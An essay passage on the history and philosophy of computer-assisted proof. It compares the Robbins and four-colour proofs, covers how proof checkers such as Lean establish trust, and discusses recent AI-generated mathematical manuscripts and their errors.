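The theorem had a more modest place within mathematics. Burkhead, who had corresponded with the Argonne group, wrote that the conjecture was no toy problem, since many able mathematicians had worked on it, but that it lay on the fringe between mathematics and logic. He added that proving something about Boolean algebra is very different from proving something in complex analysis, and that EQP had not come up with the conjecture. He wanted a mathematician's workbench that would do for mathematicians what a word processor does for writers.

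The theorem had little effect on mathematics partly because it adds nothing to what mathematicians know about Boolean algebras themselves. It shows that one can define Boolean algebra with a slightly shorter equation than Huntington's. A counterexample might have had larger consequences, because it would have given mathematicians a new kind of algebra to study.

Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, calls the Robbins conjecture "certainly the most famous theorem to be proved by an automated theorem prover". However, he states it with Huntington's equation in place of Robbins's, a version Huntington had already proved in 1933. Colton considers a result important if, for example, it has applications in its own field, implies many other results or connects areas that seemed unrelated. He concludes that computers had proved some well-known results, but none had yet both discovered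 and proved a theorem that mathematicians accept as important.

Beeson and Colton reach different verdicts on a famous prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In the 1950s Simon forecast what computers would achieve in mathematics within ten years. Beeson understands the forecast to mean that they would prove new theorems, and writes that it came true on the day of the Times article. Colton quotes the version that Simon published with Allen Newell in 1958, that a computer would "discover and prove an important mathematical theorem". The Robbins proof does not meet that condition, because Robbins had supplied the statement sixty years earlier. The SAM result of 1966 had arguably already met Beeson's looser version, within Simon's ten years.

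Later writers have mostly remembered the proof for its strangeness. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson counts it among the notable successes of computers in mathematics. He describes it as half a page long, with "substitutions so strange that for 60 years no human had found them", and contrasts it with a 200-terabyte computer proof from 2016. The half page covers only the step that EQP added in October 1996, and the full argument at that time also needed Winker's results. Stephen Wolfram is less favourable in his notes on Wolfram Science. He groups the Robbins proof with the four-colour proof among those that show signs of lacking meaningful structure and whose mathematical value is often controversial.

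Colton's and Beeson's assessments of what computers had achieved are now out of date. Beeson counted fewer than a hundred theorems whose first proof came from a computer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in the top mathematics journal if people alone had produced it. Thirty years earlier, Kolata had judged EQP's proof in much the same way, by asking what people would have thought of it if a person had found it.

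## What do the two proofs show about trusting a machine's reasoning?

Mathematicians who want to use a theorem need to know that its proof is correct, whether or not the proof is creative. They had much more trouble confirming this for the four-colour theorem than for the Robbins conjecture, even though a program did more of the work on the Robbins proof.

### MacKenzie's two ideals of proof

In *Mechanizing Proof*, MacKenzie argues that two ideals of proof now coexist. One is the argument that persuades other mathematicians. It leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in and succeeds when such readers agree that nothing important is missing. The other is the formal proof, which spells out every step in a logical language so that a machine can check it. MacKenzie had earlier linked the persuasive argument to the authority of mathematics as a discipline, and the formal proof to the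 authority of logic.

Much of the demand for formal proofs came from outside mathematics, from governments and companies that needed to predict how computer systems would behave when lives or national security depended on them. Proofs about such systems are usually long and dull, so few mathematicians would read them, and a machine check is the obvious alternative. But MacKenzie concludes that mechanising proof cannot remove the need to trust people's collective judgement.

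One can apply the same distinction to the Robbins proof, which came close to meeting both ideals, although this application is not MacKenzie's own. Appel and Haken's proof met neither ideal in 1976, because it was too long to persuade readers in the usual way and nobody had written it out as a formal proof.

### Objections to the Appel–Haken proof

Appel and Haken acknowledged in 1986 that their papers were somewhat intimidating. A reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche containing thousands of checks, and then had to take the computer's results on trust.

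Doubts about the four-colour proof lasted into the 1990s because nobody could check the computer's part by hand, and the part meant to be checked by hand was so complicated and tedious that apparently nobody had checked all of it. *Accepted proofs* (2023) adds that the computer work lacked convincing documentation.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, thinks people were right to worry about errors in the program but strangely relaxed about the ten thousand neighbourhoods examined by hand. The 800 mistakes that Laurel Appel found in the written details support this. But Paulson goes too far in saying nobody seemed bothered, since the doubts of the 1990s concerned the manual part too.

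*On the Four Color Problem* makes a different complaint, that the proof fails to explain why the answer is four. A decent proof should be "at least an explanation of why the result is true", but Appel and Haken gave a long list of configurations, each of which leads to its own contradiction. This objection would stand even if everyone were certain that the proof was correct, and it also applies to the Robbins proof.

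Checking can answer the doubts about correctness, and some people wanted to use more computing to do it. *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), from the files of the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, proposed settling the four-colour theorem with a single run of a program. Someone would first have to prove that the program outputs "yes" only if the theorem is true, and a proof checker could check that proof.

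### How McCune checked the Robbins proof

McCune wrote on the web page presenting EQP's solution that proofs found by programs "are always questionable". His remedy was to have the theorem prover write a proof object, a detailed record of every step, and pass it to a separate, very simple program that only checks steps. People could read the whole checker, and McCune thought it could probably be formally proved correct too.

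EQP could not yet write proof objects. McCune therefore used its proof to guide Otter to a proof of the same theorem, and Otter wrote the proof object that the checker tested. This also broke the argument into smaller steps. EQP ignores order and grouping, so it treats (x + y) + z and (z + y) + x as the same sum. Otter used commutativity and associativity as ordinary equations, which means that getting from one sum to the other takes three steps:

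(x + y) + z = z + (x + y), by commutativity

z + (x + y) = z + (y + x), by commutativity

z + (y + x) = (z + y) + x, by associativity.

Steps like these make a search harder, but they suit a checker because each one applies a single equation in a single place. To check EQP's own steps, the checker would have needed to match sums regardless of order and grouping, which would have made it less simple.

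McCune had Winker's lemmas checked in the same way. EQP's proof of October 1996 was incomplete without them. Once the checker had accepted both parts, it no longer mattered whether EQP had bugs.

Marciszewski mentions that the first draft of a press release on the Robbins proof included a comment by McCune on how the proof differed from that of the four-colour theorem. The US Department of Energy made a similar comparison in its own summary, without naming the four-colour theorem. Earlier attempts on famous theorems had used special-purpose software, whereas EQP was a general-purpose program and produced a relatively short proof that people or independent checkers could verify.

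Luís Cruz-Filipe makes the same distinction between the two kinds of software in *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018), and puts the four-colour proof among those that rely on a program written for one purpose. People use a general-purpose prover on many problems, which gives them more chances to notice bugs, but checkable output is a more important advantage. If EQP had printed only the word "proved", mathematicians would have had to trust it much as they had to trust Appel and Haken's programs. Hurd counts checkability as part of the achievement, describing EQP's success as the first time a computer had found a "checkable proof" of a theorem that had defeated mathematicians.

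### Why checking takes less trust than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The check works however someone found the numbers and however many mistakes they made along the way.

The same is true of EQP's proof. The checker had to test only the steps of the finished proof, which were a very small part of the program's work. A bug in EQP could have made it miss a proof, which would have left nothing to believe, or print an invalid step, which the checker should have rejected.

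A bug in Appel and Haken's programs could have done more harm. If a program had skipped some colourings of a ring, it might have wrongly reported a configuration as reducible, and the word "reducible" would not have revealed the mistake. The detailed output was little help because it was far too long for a person to check.

Modern proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, rely on the same difference between finding and checking. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes how the proof assistant of that name uses a small trusted core, the kernel, to check proofs from untrusted sources. An AI model can therefore write a thousand wrong proofs and one right one without harm, as long as the kernel rejects the wrong ones.

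### The formal proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem reached this standard in two stages. In *A new proof of the four-colour theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) announced a proof that still used a computer but was simpler than Appel and Haken's, with 633 configurations instead of more than 1,400 and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. *Accepted proofs* credits them with taking great pains to make their construction transparent. However, readers still had to trust programs written for this one theorem.

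Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research Cambridge removed that requirement in the mid-2000s. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* largely follows the proof by Robertson and colleagues, but Gonthier had the proof assistant Coq check the whole argument, including the discharging rules and all 633 configurations. He wrote the reducibility test inside Coq, proved there that any configuration that passes is reducible, and then had Coq run the test. This is close to the approach proposed about twenty years earlier in the letter in McCarthy's files.

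The Coq proof of the four-colour theorem still depends on hardware and software, but no longer on software specific to the theorem. Anyone who uses Coq for something else also tests the program this proof relies on. The Robbins proof reached a similar position within about a year of EQP's run, whereas the four-colour theorem took almost three decades.

### What a checker leaves to trust

People still have to trust the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Using several checkers written by different programmers reduces this risk, because an invalid proof would have to get past all of them. A formal proof that the checker is correct also helps, but somebody has to check that proof too, and eventually people have to rely on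 a program they have only read and tested.

The checker also runs on ordinary hardware, which can fail. Brian Hayes wrote in his American Scientist review of *Mechanizing Proof* that computers seem closer to the world of logic than any other machine, yet "no one ever has to reboot a refrigerator". A random hardware fault is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because one can rerun the check on another machine.

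A harder problem is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. This is easy to confirm for the Robbins conjecture, because its statement is a few equations with two symbols, which a reader can compare with Huntington's and Robbins's originals in a minute.

The four-colour theorem needs more care, because someone has to define maps, regions and borders in a logical language. Suppose two regions counted as neighbours even if they met only at a single point. A pie cut into five slices would then need five colours, since all the slices meet in the middle, and the theorem would be false.

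Xena gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, but these include 0 in Lean, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People tend to notice this kind of mistake because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of a statement that covered no cases.

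For some theorems, the definitions are now longer than most people would read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no definition makes the statement false, but weaker evidence that none makes it too easy to prove.

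### Does a checker replace the community's judgement?

Sociologists of scientific knowledge would see the unread definitions as support for their view that whether a theorem is accepted depends on a community's judgement. Somebody has to decide which checker is good enough and who is competent to read a definition, and a checker can't make those decisions.

Some mathematicians agree with much of this. *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie* holds that mathematics consists of many cultures with many ways of validating results, and that logic is one specialty among others rather than the foundation. On this view, a formal proof is just another way of persuading people. Aaronson gives formal proof a more central role. He writes that when mathematicians call a theorem proved, they roughly mean that "we've reached a social consensus" that all the ideas for a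 machine-checkable proof are in place.

Consensus can also fail to form. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, twelve referees worked on it for five years. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* reports that they were "99% certain" it was correct. Hales was not satisfied and started a project to prove it formally. He also recommends MacKenzie's book in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), praising MacKenzie's "fine sensitivity to mathematics", so an enthusiast for formal proof can also take the sociology seriously.

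The best reply to the sociologists is that a checker leaves much less for the community to judge. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which the proof checker Lean eases by reducing the need for repeated manual checking. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians like it mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met. If a stranger contributes a proof of an agreed statement, the others can run the checker without asking who the stranger is.

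This seems right about the steps of a proof, and it is a large gain, because running a checker can settle what twelve referees could not settle in five years. But the reply assumes that people have agreed on the statement and can run the checker, which is not always easy. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most mathematicians would have to take someone else's word that the check had succeeded.

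### The manuscripts of October 2026

A recent test of the comparison came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal AI model. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

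None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, as Xena confirms. A sign error is the kind of mistake that a checker catches, but three withdrawals are very little evidence that papers with code are more reliable. If one picked three of the 722 papers at random, the chance that none had code would be about 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 17 per cent. Since all three failed because of the same error, it is fairer to count them as one case, and then the chance is 55 per cent.

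The papers without code may differ from the rest in other ways. One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes, a topic within the study of the Hodge conjecture, which is a famous open problem in geometry. A current attempt just to state that conjecture in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library. The paper may have lacked code because its subject is hard to formalise, rather than because anyone took less care over it.

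OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. Counting how many of those 14 had Lean code, and checking whether the code covered the faulty parts, would be a better test than the three withdrawals.

What a Lean check establishes also depends on the statement in the code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems for which OpenAI supplied Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main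 result. The Xena post's author saw no reason to expect these papers to fail further tests, but people had not yet carried out all of those tests.

McCune had much less to sort out in 1996, with one short theorem, a few lemmas and a checker that a person could read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One danger is that a wrong definition in a library that everyone uses could spread to many later theorems, much as OpenAI's sign error spread to two other papers, while the proofs that relied on it might still pass the checker.
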